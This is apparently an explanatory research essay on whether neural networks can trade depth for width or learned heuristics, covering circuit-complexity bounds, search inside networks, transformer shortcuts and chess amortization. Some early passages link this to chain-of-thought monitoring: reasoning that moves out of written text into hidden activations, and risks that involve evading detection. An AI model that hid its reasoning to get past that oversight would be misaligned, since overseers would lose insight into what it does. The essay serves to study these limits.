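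Some experiments also suggest that width is a poor substitute for depth. Liu and colleagues cite results from a simulated humanoid robot, where networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wide networks had roughly 100 times as many weights between their hidden layers. The wide networks may have been able to represent a good policy that training didn't find, so the result doesn't prove that they were too shallow, but amortization only works if training can find the policy.

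The same paper points to mathematics benchmarks on which one long chain of reasoning beats a majority vote among several shorter ones for the same number of tokens. Voting is a crude way to use parallel computation because no attempt can use another's results, so this comparison is weaker evidence about what a wide network could do.

### Stored answers and the definition of depth

The limit on circuit size is meant to exclude giant lookup tables. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to say that a system does no sophisticated serial reasoning merely because someone could, in principle, store its answer to every input. They admit that their size limit may still allow other unnatural circuits they haven't thought of. For practical decisions, they suggest it may be wise to count only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

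Sheffield and colleagues replace the polynomial limit with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations, because "polynomial" describes how size grows across a family of networks and has no definite meaning for a single network.

They estimate that the cap is about a million times what current frontier models need, but it still excludes complete tables for all but the shortest texts. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a table with a row for every possible four-token text would need about 5 × 10²¹ rows. A table for five-token texts would need about 10²⁷, which is over the cap.

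They don't worry about setting the cap too high, because complexity theorists doubt that a modest amount of extra width can make up for less depth *in general*. Someone who believes in learned heuristics can agree, because their view requires only that such trades exist for the tasks people care about, and only to a useful level of accuracy.

Sheffield and colleagues also require a circuit that represents a network to behave the same way as the network, though it may differ in details such as rounding. A shallower model that only matches the original's benchmark scores doesn't count. Suppose a company trains a 30-layer model to imitate a 120-layer one, and the two get the same scores. The larger model's measured depth stays the same, because the two may behave quite differently outside the tests. This makes sense for a measure of how much hidden reasoning the larger model *could* do. But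 the company now has a model with about a quarter of the depth that does equally well on everything it tested.

Sheffield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a training method that teaches a model to fold several steps of written reasoning into one forward pass. The method adds no layers, so the measured depth stays the same. This is a direct form of amortization, because the model does more in each pass with the same number of serial steps. A low opaque serial depth therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do only a little reasoning without writing it down. They recommend tracking opaque serial depth alongside, rather than instead of, tests of what models can do without a chain of thought.

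### From the theorems to real tasks

The complexity results depend on conjectures. Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰, let alone that P-complete problems require great depth. But decades of failure to find shallow circuits for P-complete problems are good evidence that none exist, and many theorists are confident of this, so the reliance on conjectures is probably the least serious problem for the position.

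A larger limitation is that the results are asymptotic: they describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. No one can tell from their theorem whether a 60-layer model will start to fail at chains of 50 rules or 5,000. The Gemma figures, by contrast, give a definite number of steps for the network but none for any task. To show that a model lacks the depth to plan a cyberattack, we would need to know the minimum number of steps this takes, and no one has a way to work that out.

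Upper bounds on serial steps suit a claim about limits, because a network can't use more steps than its bound allows. But it may use far fewer, so a high bound can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, runs a repetitive normalization on just 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. These operations involve no learned weights, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high depth as a flaw in their measure.

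The results also concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical instances of a problem that is inherently serial in general. For example, a company's rulebook might contain 10,000 rules but no chain of deductions longer than eight. A model with enough layers for eight deductions would then answer every question about it correctly, even though Horn satisfiability as a whole is P-complete.

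Most tasks also don't require an exact optimum. Liu and colleagues mention that planners can limit the depth they need by ignoring distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that ignores rewards more than 44 steps away gives up less than 1 percent of the largest total an agent could earn, however long the process runs, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to plan 459 steps ahead to get the same guarantee. If the only reward comes at the end of a long project, a planner that ignores distant rewards can miss it entirely. The shortcut also doesn't help in the game with the logic gates, where the reward comes immediately and the whole difficulty is in working out which answer earns it.

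Approximation therefore lets shallow planners succeed on some tasks but not others. Merrill and Sabharwal note that theorists have shown some problems to be hard even to approximate. For most of what people ask language models to do, no one has shown whether approximation is hard.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably require extended reasoning, but they call this an open question. Some dangerous actions may take very little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to require a chain of thought as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their internal activations.

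## The case that networks combine heuristics with a short parallel search

On the mixture view, a network may combine search with heuristics. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, one commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed, and thought networks might already be learning something like this.

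### A continuum between search and heuristics

Vendrov takes his sense of "search" from Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*. In Demski's terms, a selection process can try any option, evaluate it and try again, and only its final answer counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile's guidance system, gets one attempt, and every choice along the way affects the result.

How much a system relies on heuristics rather than search depends on how much computation it needs to evaluate an option. If evaluation took no computation, the system could check every option and return the best one, without any judgment about where to look. As evaluation takes more computation, the system can check fewer options, so it depends more on picking good ones to check. If it can't check any, it has to produce one answer directly, as a pure heuristic does.

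Demski also points out that real systems nest search and control inside each other. Playing a chess game is a control problem because the program can't take moves back, but it picks each move by searching. Deciding which line to search next is also a control problem, because the program can't recover the computing time it spends on a bad line.

*Searching for Searching for Search* applies this to networks. A forward pass can't run a search of unlimited length, so a network has to approximate one with heuristics for parts of the search, such as generating, eliminating, scoring or merging options. The essay suggests that researchers look for these parts instead of a complete search algorithm.

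### How learned judgment shrinks a search

The earlier example of six turns with 30 possible moves each had 729 million lines of play. If Vendrov's imaginary network divided its 100 million multiply-adds per step among them, each line would get about a seventh of one multiply-add. If the network had instead learned a policy that ranks the moves in any position, and kept only the two highest-ranked moves at each turn, 2⁶ = 64 lines would remain. A wide network could hold all of them at once, with about 1.6 million multiply-adds per step for each line.

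The policy does most of the narrowing in this example. Going from 729 million lines to one takes about 29.4 halvings, of which the policy accounts for 23.4 and the search for the other six. Vendrov considers a program less search-like when the search contributes only a small part of the result, so he would probably place this network nearer the heuristic end.

The policy saves computation by dropping moves, but the search then can't consider them. If the best move is among the policy's top two 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes at different turns are independent, all six moves of the best line survive only 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). At 99 percent per move, the line survives 94 percent of the time. Keeping three moves instead of two would help, but it raises the number of lines from 64 to 729. The policy is most likely to drop a move that looks terrible at first, such as giving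 up the queen to force checkmate four moves later.

A policy reduces the number of moves considered at each position, but not the number of moves the network must look ahead. At eight steps per move, as before, a six-move search still takes 48 of the network's 50 steps. With a learned value estimate, the network can search two moves ahead, evaluate the resulting positions and stop, which takes 16 steps and leaves 34 for everything else. In the row of ten states described earlier, the values were exact, so comparing neighboring states was enough.

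Value estimates are less reliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the chess program Stockfish handled this. Its handcrafted evaluation was considered accurate only for "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks left to resolve, so Stockfish ran a small extra search to reach a quiet position before evaluating. A learned estimate may be accurate in more positions, but some will still need a few more moves of look-ahead.

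Learned judgment can also let each step of a plan cover more rounds of play. *Clarifying mesa optimization*, an essay about what search inside a network might look like, notes that a strong chess player may know the best play for the next five rounds in a familiar type of position without calculating it. Six such steps would cover 30 rounds. Soar saves steps in the same way with macro-operators, but this works only when the sequence has come up often enough to learn.

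### How small a search can be

Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero shows how much a trained network can reduce search. The network gives a probability for each move and estimates the game's outcome. The tree search favors moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't yet explored much. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

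Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the most promising lines. AlphaZero ran a large network on specialized chips for each position, so it may not have done less computing overall. Still, the match is good evidence that better judgment can make up for examining far fewer positions.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports that search also makes language models much stronger players. In its "external" method, a model guides a tree search and evaluates the positions without help from a chess engine. In its "internal" method, the model writes out a search tree as text and then chooses a move. With search, the models reached grandmaster level in chess on a search budget closer to a human player's.

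Neither result shows that the remaining search fits into one forward pass. AlphaZero runs its network repeatedly, and each simulation uses what earlier ones found. A model that writes out its search tree gets its serial steps from the tokens it writes, which people can read. Also, 4.8 million positions is far more than 64 lines.

### Parallel shortcuts

Even with a good policy and a good value estimate, each further move costs depth unless a parallel shortcut exists. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* studies such shortcuts for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and changes state each time it reads an input:

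qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t steps, σₜ is the input at step t, and δ is the rule for getting from one state to the next. The inputs can be actions and the states situations, such as a walker's steps left or right and its position in a corridor. Computing the final state then means predicting where a plan leads.

Following the walker takes one step per action. The shortcut combines maps, much as repeated squaring does, except that each action has its own map, which shows where that action leads from every cell. Combining neighboring maps in pairs reduces eight actions to a single map in three rounds. The same method works for every finite-state machine.

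The construction must be wide enough to handle whole maps, and the width of its feed-forward networks grows with the square of the number of states. A corridor of 100 cells is easy, but chess has far too many positions for a network to list where a move would lead from each one.

A network can simulate some machines with a constant number of layers, however long the input is. The simplest example is a light switch that each input either flips or leaves alone, where the network has to work out whether the light is on at the end. One layer is enough, because attention can count all the flips at once and the feed-forward network can check whether the total is odd. The walker in the corridor needs two layers. The network first finds the last time the walker bumped into an end wall, then works out the current cell from the number of steps left and right since then.

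Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any machine in a much larger class, the *solvable* machines, can be broken down into counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that keep a value until an input overwrites it. A transformer can run each of these parts in one layer. The number of parts it has to chain together depends on the machine's number of states, so it doesn't grow with the length of the input.

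Tracking the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is not solvable in this sense. Under the paper's limits on width and numerical precision, no fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth, and most theorists think it is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, logarithmic depth is the best a transformer can do on this task.

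These theorems show that shortcuts exist, but not that training can find them. The paper reports training small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 machines on random sequences of 100 inputs. Each transformer saw at most a million sequences. Even a machine with only two possible inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, so the transformers couldn't have memorized the answers. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Many runs went badly, though, and sometimes a network got worse with more training.

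The learned shortcuts were also brittle. On the light-switch task, about half the inputs in the training sequences were "flip", and accuracy fell when the researchers changed that proportion. The networks had probably learned to count the flips and match each count to odd or even. If each of 100 inputs has an even chance of being "flip", fewer than one sequence in a billion will contain 80 or more flips, so the training data almost certainly included no such counts. A network that updated the switch's state after each input would not depend on the count.

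Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one input at a time, stayed at 100 percent in these tests. The researchers got transformers to match it by training them to write down the state after each input and to attend mostly to recent text. Transformers trained this way no longer use the shortcut, because the written states supply the serial steps.

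Another limitation for a network that plans is that the shortcuts only apply to complete plans. In a world with few states, a network that proposes 64 six-move plans at once can check where they all lead in three rounds. But a policy needs the position after turn three to select its two top-ranked moves for turn four. To avoid this dependence, the network would have to propose whole plans from the starting position, before computing where the first moves lead. A learned shortcut is also most likely to give wrong answers in unusual situations, where search would be most valuable.

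### Would a network learn a reusable search procedure?

John Wentworth replied to Vendrov in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He thinks people who doubt networks will search are often picturing a crude method that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar instead looks for a free slot first, because time is their tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be.

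Wentworth argues that a search procedure can generate its own heuristics by dropping some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, and its length is a rough estimate of the remaining distance. The search can then start with the corridors that shorten that line. This method works for any start and any exit, so a network that learned it would not need separate heuristics for each destination. Wentworth expects training to favor such general methods because they take fewer weights to store.

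His other argument is that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind. A procedure that accepts any start and any goal can therefore be reused many times within one problem, which is another reason to expect training to produce it.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov called the point about generating heuristics a strong argument and said he was now substantially more inclined to expect networks to learn something like A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance. He still doubted that training favors compact programs. If it did, he thought, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice quality dropped sharply when models were shrunk below about half their size. Another commenter,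 Lucius Bushnaq, saw no reason to expect more shrinkage than that and thought removing half the weights was already a lot.

Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion only for networks that reuse their layers. In a standard transformer, layer 30 can't call a routine stored in layer 10, so the network has to learn the routine a second time. Looped transformers remove this obstacle, and if leading models now use them, Wentworth's argument is stronger than it was in 2022. But with three or four loops, a routine that takes up the whole loop can run only three or four times per token.

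A third commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether Wentworth's method still involves trying out options at some point. Wentworth answered that this works very badly on big problems but is fine on small ones, so most of the effort goes into reducing a big problem to small ones. His answer is close to the mixture view, although the reduction may take many dependent steps.

*Clarifying mesa optimization* also predicts a mixture, but a messier one, a "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows elements from several optimization procedures. (Mesa-optimization is optimization that a trained network performs, as opposed to the optimization that trains it.) The essay compares this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a real tree search, but years of slower calculation have shaped their instincts.

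Part of the essay's reasoning is that textbook search algorithms suit a standard network badly because they repeat the same operation many times, and the network needs a new copy of that operation for each repetition. A network that used its *n* layers for *n* steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used them for heuristics. Layers are better suited to narrowing down options. Attention can pick a few out of many, a feed-forward network can work on those, and a later layer can evaluate the results.

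Researchers can test the disagreement between the essay and Wentworth. The essay predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one tree search could work for both games. If Wentworth is right, the model should use at least some of the same circuits for both.

The essay also predicts that networks won't learn the textbook method for the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Small versions may be an exception, because the textbook method considers one item at a time and updates the best value for every possible weight in parallel. Ten items therefore take about ten rounds, which would fit into a 50-layer network.

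### What each position predicts

The three positions often agree about whether a network will solve a problem, but they give different reasons for its failures.

| | Heuristics suffice | Limited depth restricts networks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problems a network fails | Those unlike its training data | Those that need too many dependent steps, even if the type is familiar | Those where the best option looks bad at first, or where the payoff lies beyond a short look-ahead |
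| What would help most | More training and more weights | More layers, or written reasoning | A better policy and value estimate, with more layers to look further ahead |
| What the network computes before it chooses | Mainly features of the present situation | No specific prediction | A few possible futures, which affect the choice |

Researchers can separate the first two positions by comparing problems that are equally familiar but need different numbers of dependent steps. If learned heuristics suffice, the longer problems should be only a little harder, and a wider network with more training should close most of the gap. If depth is the constraint, accuracy should fall steeply beyond some length, and adding layers should increase that length. The networks have to train on long problems too, because a brittle shortcut learned from short examples also fails on long inputs, so a fall in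 accuracy alone wouldn't show that depth is the constraint.

The mixture view is harder to refute, because it allows for both kinds of failure. Its most distinctive prediction is that a network that chooses a move by looking ahead should represent some of the moves that would follow, and that disrupting those representations should change its choice. Researchers have reported such representations in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, but their presence alone does not show that a network looks ahead, since a good heuristic could produce them as a by-product. If researchers could erase the information about future moves from many strong networks without affecting their play, that would be strong evidence against the mixture view.

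## Which problems can be solved in advance, and at what cost in size

How much depth a network can replace with width depends on what stays the same from one problem to the next. A route planner for a single city always uses the same map, and only the start and destination change. If the city has 1,000 stops, a table with a million entries can hold the best first move for every trip. A network that has learned this table, or the regularities behind it, can choose each move without searching.

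If every request comes with a new map, no table can cover them all, but the planner can still use the parallel shortcut of combining a table of one-step routes with itself ten times. Each round takes a billion checks (1,000 possible midpoints for each of a million pairs of stops), whereas a step-by-step search from one start visits each stop only once. The shortcut reduces depth but requires far more work, though the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of stops.

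Other problems, such as the circuit value problem, have a different structure in each instance and no known shortcut. If circuit value is inherently serial, as most theorists believe, a shallow network that correctly evaluates every circuit of logic gates needs a width that grows faster than any fixed power of the circuit's size.

A problem whose structure never changes may still need a large network. The rules of chess are fixed, but there are far too many positions to store in a table, so a network has to rely on regularities. The size it needs depends on how complicated the best move is as a function of the position.

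### What it costs to remove a layer

Theorists have worked out how much extra size is needed to make up for missing layers in one weak type of circuit, which consists of AND, OR and NOT gates. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. The standard test problem is parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of n input bits are 1.

A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of n bits by feeding the outputs of many AND gates into one OR gate. Each AND gate has to read all n bits, because flipping a bit it skipped would change the parity without changing the gate's output. A gate that reads every bit recognizes only one input, and half of the 2ⁿ possible inputs have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates. For 100 bits, this is about 6 × 10²⁹ gates.

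A third layer makes the circuit far smaller. The circuit can split the 100 bits into ten groups of ten, compute the parity of each group and then compute the parity of the ten results. Each of these small parities takes two layers, but the upper layer of the first stage can merge with the lower layer of the second because both can consist of AND gates. The whole circuit then has three layers and about 10,750 gates.

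The same trick works with more layers. *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC⁰* (2011) gives the size of a parity circuit with d layers as roughly

n · 2^(n^(1/(d−1))).

Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that no circuit of this type can do much better. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of his proof. It shows that, for large enough n, a circuit with d layers needs at least exp(c · n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c depends only on d. For a million bits, the grouping method uses about 114 million gates with seven layers but more than 10³⁰⁰ with three.

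Håstad's proof fixes most of the input bits at random. Many gates then have a constant output (an AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0), and what remains is usually simple. Suppose an OR gate combines AND gates that each read at most ten bits, and one input bit in 200 stays free. By the switching lemma, the central step of the proof, the chance that finding the output still requires checking more than 20 bits one at a time is at most (10 × 1/200 × 10)²⁰, or about one in a million. Any function that simple also has a compact form with the AND and OR layers in the opposite order, so one layer can merge with its neighbor. Parity doesn't simplify like this, because the parity of the free bits still depends on every one of them. If the original circuit is too small, repeating these steps reduces it to two layers whose gates read too few bits to compute parity.

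### Why the theorem does not apply to transformers

A transformer can compute parity easily because it can count. Threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, are a better model of what it can do than AND and OR gates. For 100 bits, the first layer can have 100 threshold gates, with k running from 1 to 100. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If seven bits are 1, the first seven gates output 1 and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight bits are 1, the total is 0.

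So 101 threshold gates do in two layers what takes 6 × 10²⁹ AND gates. The number of wires is about n², because each of the n gates reads all n bits. *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018) cites a proof by Paturi and Saks that two layers of majority gates can't use many fewer. (The light switch that a one-layer transformer can simulate by counting flips is the same problem.)

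Theorists can prove only weak lower bounds on the size of deeper threshold circuits. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) cites a result by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks that a circuit with d layers needs at least n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, for some constant c. If c were 2, the lower bound for a ten-layer circuit on a million bits would be only 1.4 percent more than a million wires. *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* (2018) reports that no bound better than linear was then known for circuits with depth on the order of log log n or more. For a million inputs, log log n is between four and five.

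Chen and Tell showed that bounds just slightly stronger than the known ones would be enough to prove that some problems need more than polynomial size. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017) proposed a possible way to show that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can't solve every problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. Few theorists expect such circuits to be that powerful, but nobody had ruled this out at the time.

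Håstad's theorem shows that reducing a circuit's depth can require an exponential increase in its size, but only for circuits much weaker than a transformer. The claim that a shallow transformer would need a similar increase rests on the conjecture that problems such as circuit value are inherently serial.

### Simple rules with complicated answers

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that decision problems with fixed and very simple rules can require exponentially large networks. They did this by counting the straight pieces in the graph of a network's output. The graph consists of such pieces when the input is a single number and the units are ReLUs, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. One hidden layer of m units can produce at most m + 1 pieces, and each further layer can multiply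 that number by up to m + 1.

The state in their problem is a number between 0 and 1, written as a row of binary digits. On each turn the player earns a point if the first digit is 1, then picks one of two actions. Both actions shift the digits one place to the left and drop the first digit. The second action also adds 2⁻ᴴ, which can turn digit H of the new state from 0 into 1, but it subtracts a small amount from the player's score. H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and is roughly how many turns ahead rewards matter. With γ = 0.95, H is 20.

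Each added 1 brings a reward only when it reaches the front, H turns later. The best policy is to pay the fee whenever digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. As a function of s, this policy switches repeatedly between the two actions and has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or about 2.1 million for H = 20, while the rule for each action has at most three pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need about 2.1 million units to reproduce the policy. A network with seven hidden layers of seven units each could have enough pieces, since 8⁷ = 2²¹, but this count alone doesn't show that it could form the right function.

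Dong and colleagues prove that even an approximate policy, if it earns at least 92 percent of the best possible total, needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width therefore can't stay that close to the optimum as H increases. But by their formula for the best total, a player who never pays the fee already earns about 76 percent of the optimum at H = 20, so the exponential requirement applies only to part of the remaining 24 percent.

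The proof is valid, but it depends on the state being presented as one number, which hides the regularity. A network that received the binary digits separately would only have to read digit H + 1.

If the player plans by using the rules to look k steps ahead and then applies a stored value function, that function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces, so each step of look-ahead halves the number of pieces. With H = 20, looking ten steps ahead reduces it from 2.1 million to 2,048. A wide network could compare the 1,024 possible action sequences in parallel, but it must compute the ten steps of each sequence in order unless it has a shortcut.

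To see whether such problems are common, Dong and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 sets of rules, with at most four pieces for each action and a horizon of ten turns. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 percent of the sets. When they used a method designed to produce more jagged rules, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of the sets.

In one of the generated problems, the best policy had 765 pieces and the best value function had about 40,000. DQN, a standard method that learns values, did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. Three steps of planning with learned rules were enough to find one. The network had enough units for a policy with 765 pieces but not for the exact value function, so a method that learned the policy directly might have done better.

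The same researchers did not find this difficulty in realistic tasks. They tried several simulated robots, including a humanoid and a hand turning a cube, and in every case a large enough network matched the best known performance. Planning made learning faster but stopped helping once the network had trained for long enough. This is good evidence that heuristics suffice for this kind of robot control, though the best known performance may fall short of the best possible.

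### Policies can be simpler than values

A player may know what to do without knowing whether it will work. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a problem that amounts to a row of lights. Each move flips two of them, and the player earns a reward when all the lights are off. Choosing a move is simple because the player only has to switch off two lights that are on. But the player can reach the goal only if an even number of lights are on at the start, so predicting success requires computing parity.

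Håstad's theorem implies that constant-depth AND/OR circuits of polynomial size can't make this prediction, although they can represent the rules of the game. A neural network can make it by counting, so the example doesn't establish a limit on neural networks. Feng and Zhong (2023) point out in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that Zhu and colleagues' broader class of examples has the same weakness. Those examples depend on computing a majority, which a network with a constant number of layers can do.

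Feng and Zhong constructed harder problems. In one, the player sees a diagram of logic gates whose outputs are unknown. On each turn the player picks a gate, and if its inputs are known, the environment fills in its output. The player earns a reward if the final output is 1. The best policy is easy for a shallow network because some gate is always ready to evaluate. Predicting the reward from the start means solving the circuit value problem, so no network with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the value function unless TC⁰ equals P.

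In the earlier game, the player had to name the circuit's output immediately, so even choosing the right action was inherently serial. In this game, the environment carries out one serial step on each turn, so the player doesn't need the depth to do it internally. An agent that can try things and observe the results may therefore need much less depth than one that has to work out the results in advance.

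The paper's other main construction makes the policy hard as well. The player sees a logical formula and can either give up at once for half a point or set its variables one at a time, earning a full point if the formula ends up true. The right first move depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Unless TC⁰ equals NP, no constant-depth network of polynomial width can represent this policy.

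That result is weaker evidence about depth than it may seem. A sufficiently wide machine could test every setting at once in a few steps, and 30 variables have only about a billion settings. But the number doubles with each extra variable, and no known method avoids exponential work on the hardest formulas, so more layers alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Feng and Zhong also tested how hard these functions are to approximate in four simulated robot tasks. They trained an agent on each task, then trained networks of various sizes to predict the environment's behavior, the agent's actions and the value of those actions. With every network size and every dataset, from 30,000 to 300,000 examples, the values were the hardest to approximate and the environment's behavior was the easiest.

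If value estimates are also harder to represent than move choices more widely, that is a problem for the mixture view, because a search that stops after two or three moves needs a value estimate for the positions it reaches. But the search only has to compare a few options, so it may not need accurate values for all of them.

### Training a transformer to search a graph

Finding a path through an unfamiliar graph is a good test of whether training can discover a parallel shortcut, because one is known to exist. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed acyclic graphs, which are points joined by one-way connections that never form a loop. Each input gave the connections in random order, along with a start and a goal. The network had to output the next point on a path to the goal in one forward pass.

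The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps a searcher has to look ahead to choose correctly. In randomly generated graphs, one or two steps are usually enough, so the researchers also built a balanced training set in which every number of steps was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. The networks in the first comparison had six layers, handled graphs of up to 41 points and trained on 883 million examples. The table shows their accuracy on new graphs.

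| Training graphs | 4 steps | 5 steps | 12 steps | 14 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 12 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 20 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

A graph of 41 points has room for only two branches of 20 steps, so 49 percent at that distance is about what guessing would give. All three networks had the same number of layers, so the large differences between them came from the training data, not depth.

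Saparov and colleagues then traced which attention operations affected the answers. In the successful networks, the vector for each point recorded a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets. For example, if point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, then point 5 is reachable from point 1. The sets can double in size with every layer. In the network trained on all distances, they found a complete chain of these merges behind more than 90 percent of the examples they checked at every distance, compared with at most 5 percent in an untrained network.

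This search runs inside a single forward pass and uses width in place of depth. The network expands the reachable sets of all the points at once instead of following one promising route, so with n points it may have to keep track of up to n² pairs.

The method became much harder to learn as the graphs grew. For each maximum graph size, up to about 50 points, the researchers trained an eight-layer model 14 times with 236 million examples. The share of runs that reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the training problems fell to almost zero at the larger sizes. Lack of depth can't explain this, because eight rounds of doubling can cover 256 steps.

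Extra width didn't help either. For graphs of up to 31 points, Saparov and colleagues widened the networks from 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights (not counting those that encode the input tokens). The larger networks made faster progress at first, but there was no clear relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to find the solution. Training is therefore the weak point in the argument that heuristics suffice, because gradient descent often fails to find the right function even though the network has room for it.

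Letting the network write down its search made the task easier but did not solve the problem. In one version, the network learned to continue a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can and then backtracks. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn the task. Similar problems arose in a second version, which alternated between choosing a visited point and extending the path from it.

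These networks were tiny compared with current language models and were trained only on this task. The researchers acknowledge that much larger networks might learn to search, and suggest that looped transformers or a curriculum that moves from easy graphs to harder ones might also help. Their experiments show that a shortcut can be hard to learn even when a network has more than enough layers to compute it.

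### Learning solutions or learning the search

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared the resources needed to learn answers directly with those needed to learn to search for them. They trained transformers from scratch to find shortest paths through mazes. Some models saw only each maze and its solution. Others also saw a written record of how the path-finding algorithm A\* had solved it, and learned to write out such a record before giving the path.

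Lehnert and colleagues trained models with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters on datasets of different sizes. Even the smallest model that wrote out its search clearly outperformed a much larger one trained only on solutions. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the solution-only model did much worse, while the models that wrote out their search remained fairly accurate. It caught up with the weakest of them only with the largest datasets. The researchers estimate that writing out the search reduced the model size needed by a factor of five to ten and the number of training examples by a factor of ten.

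These figures overstate the saving in data, because the search records made each training sequence 10 to 100 times longer. A tenth as many examples could still contain at least as much text. The models that searched also did far more computation for each answer. The solution-only models wrote out the path step by step, so they didn't have to answer in one forward pass, but they had to choose the first step without exploring any alternatives in writing.

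Since shortest paths have a parallel shortcut, the poor results of the solution-only models don't prove that they lacked depth. The models improved with more data, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty was in learning, as in the graph experiments.

Lehnert and colleagues then amortized part of the search on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They had a trained model solve the same training puzzles several times, kept any search record that was shorter than the original and still led to an optimal solution, and trained the model further on these shorter records. The resulting Searchformer model found optimal solutions to 93.7 percent of new Sokoban puzzles and wrote out searches up to 26.8 percent shorter than those of A\*.

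## How far chess networks get without search

Chess is a good game for measuring how much search a network can replace with learned evaluation. Its search programs are strong enough to evaluate billions of training positions, and nearly every game soon reaches a position that no training set contains. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time.

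### Learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games people played on Lichess, an online chess site, and extracted about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to compute. The researchers released the positions and estimates as a dataset called ChessBench.

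Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers turned these scores into percentages with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · centipawns))

A lead of one pawn gives a win probability of 59 percent, and three pawns gives 75 percent. Each network was trained to predict, from a position and a move, which of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100 percent contained Stockfish's estimate.

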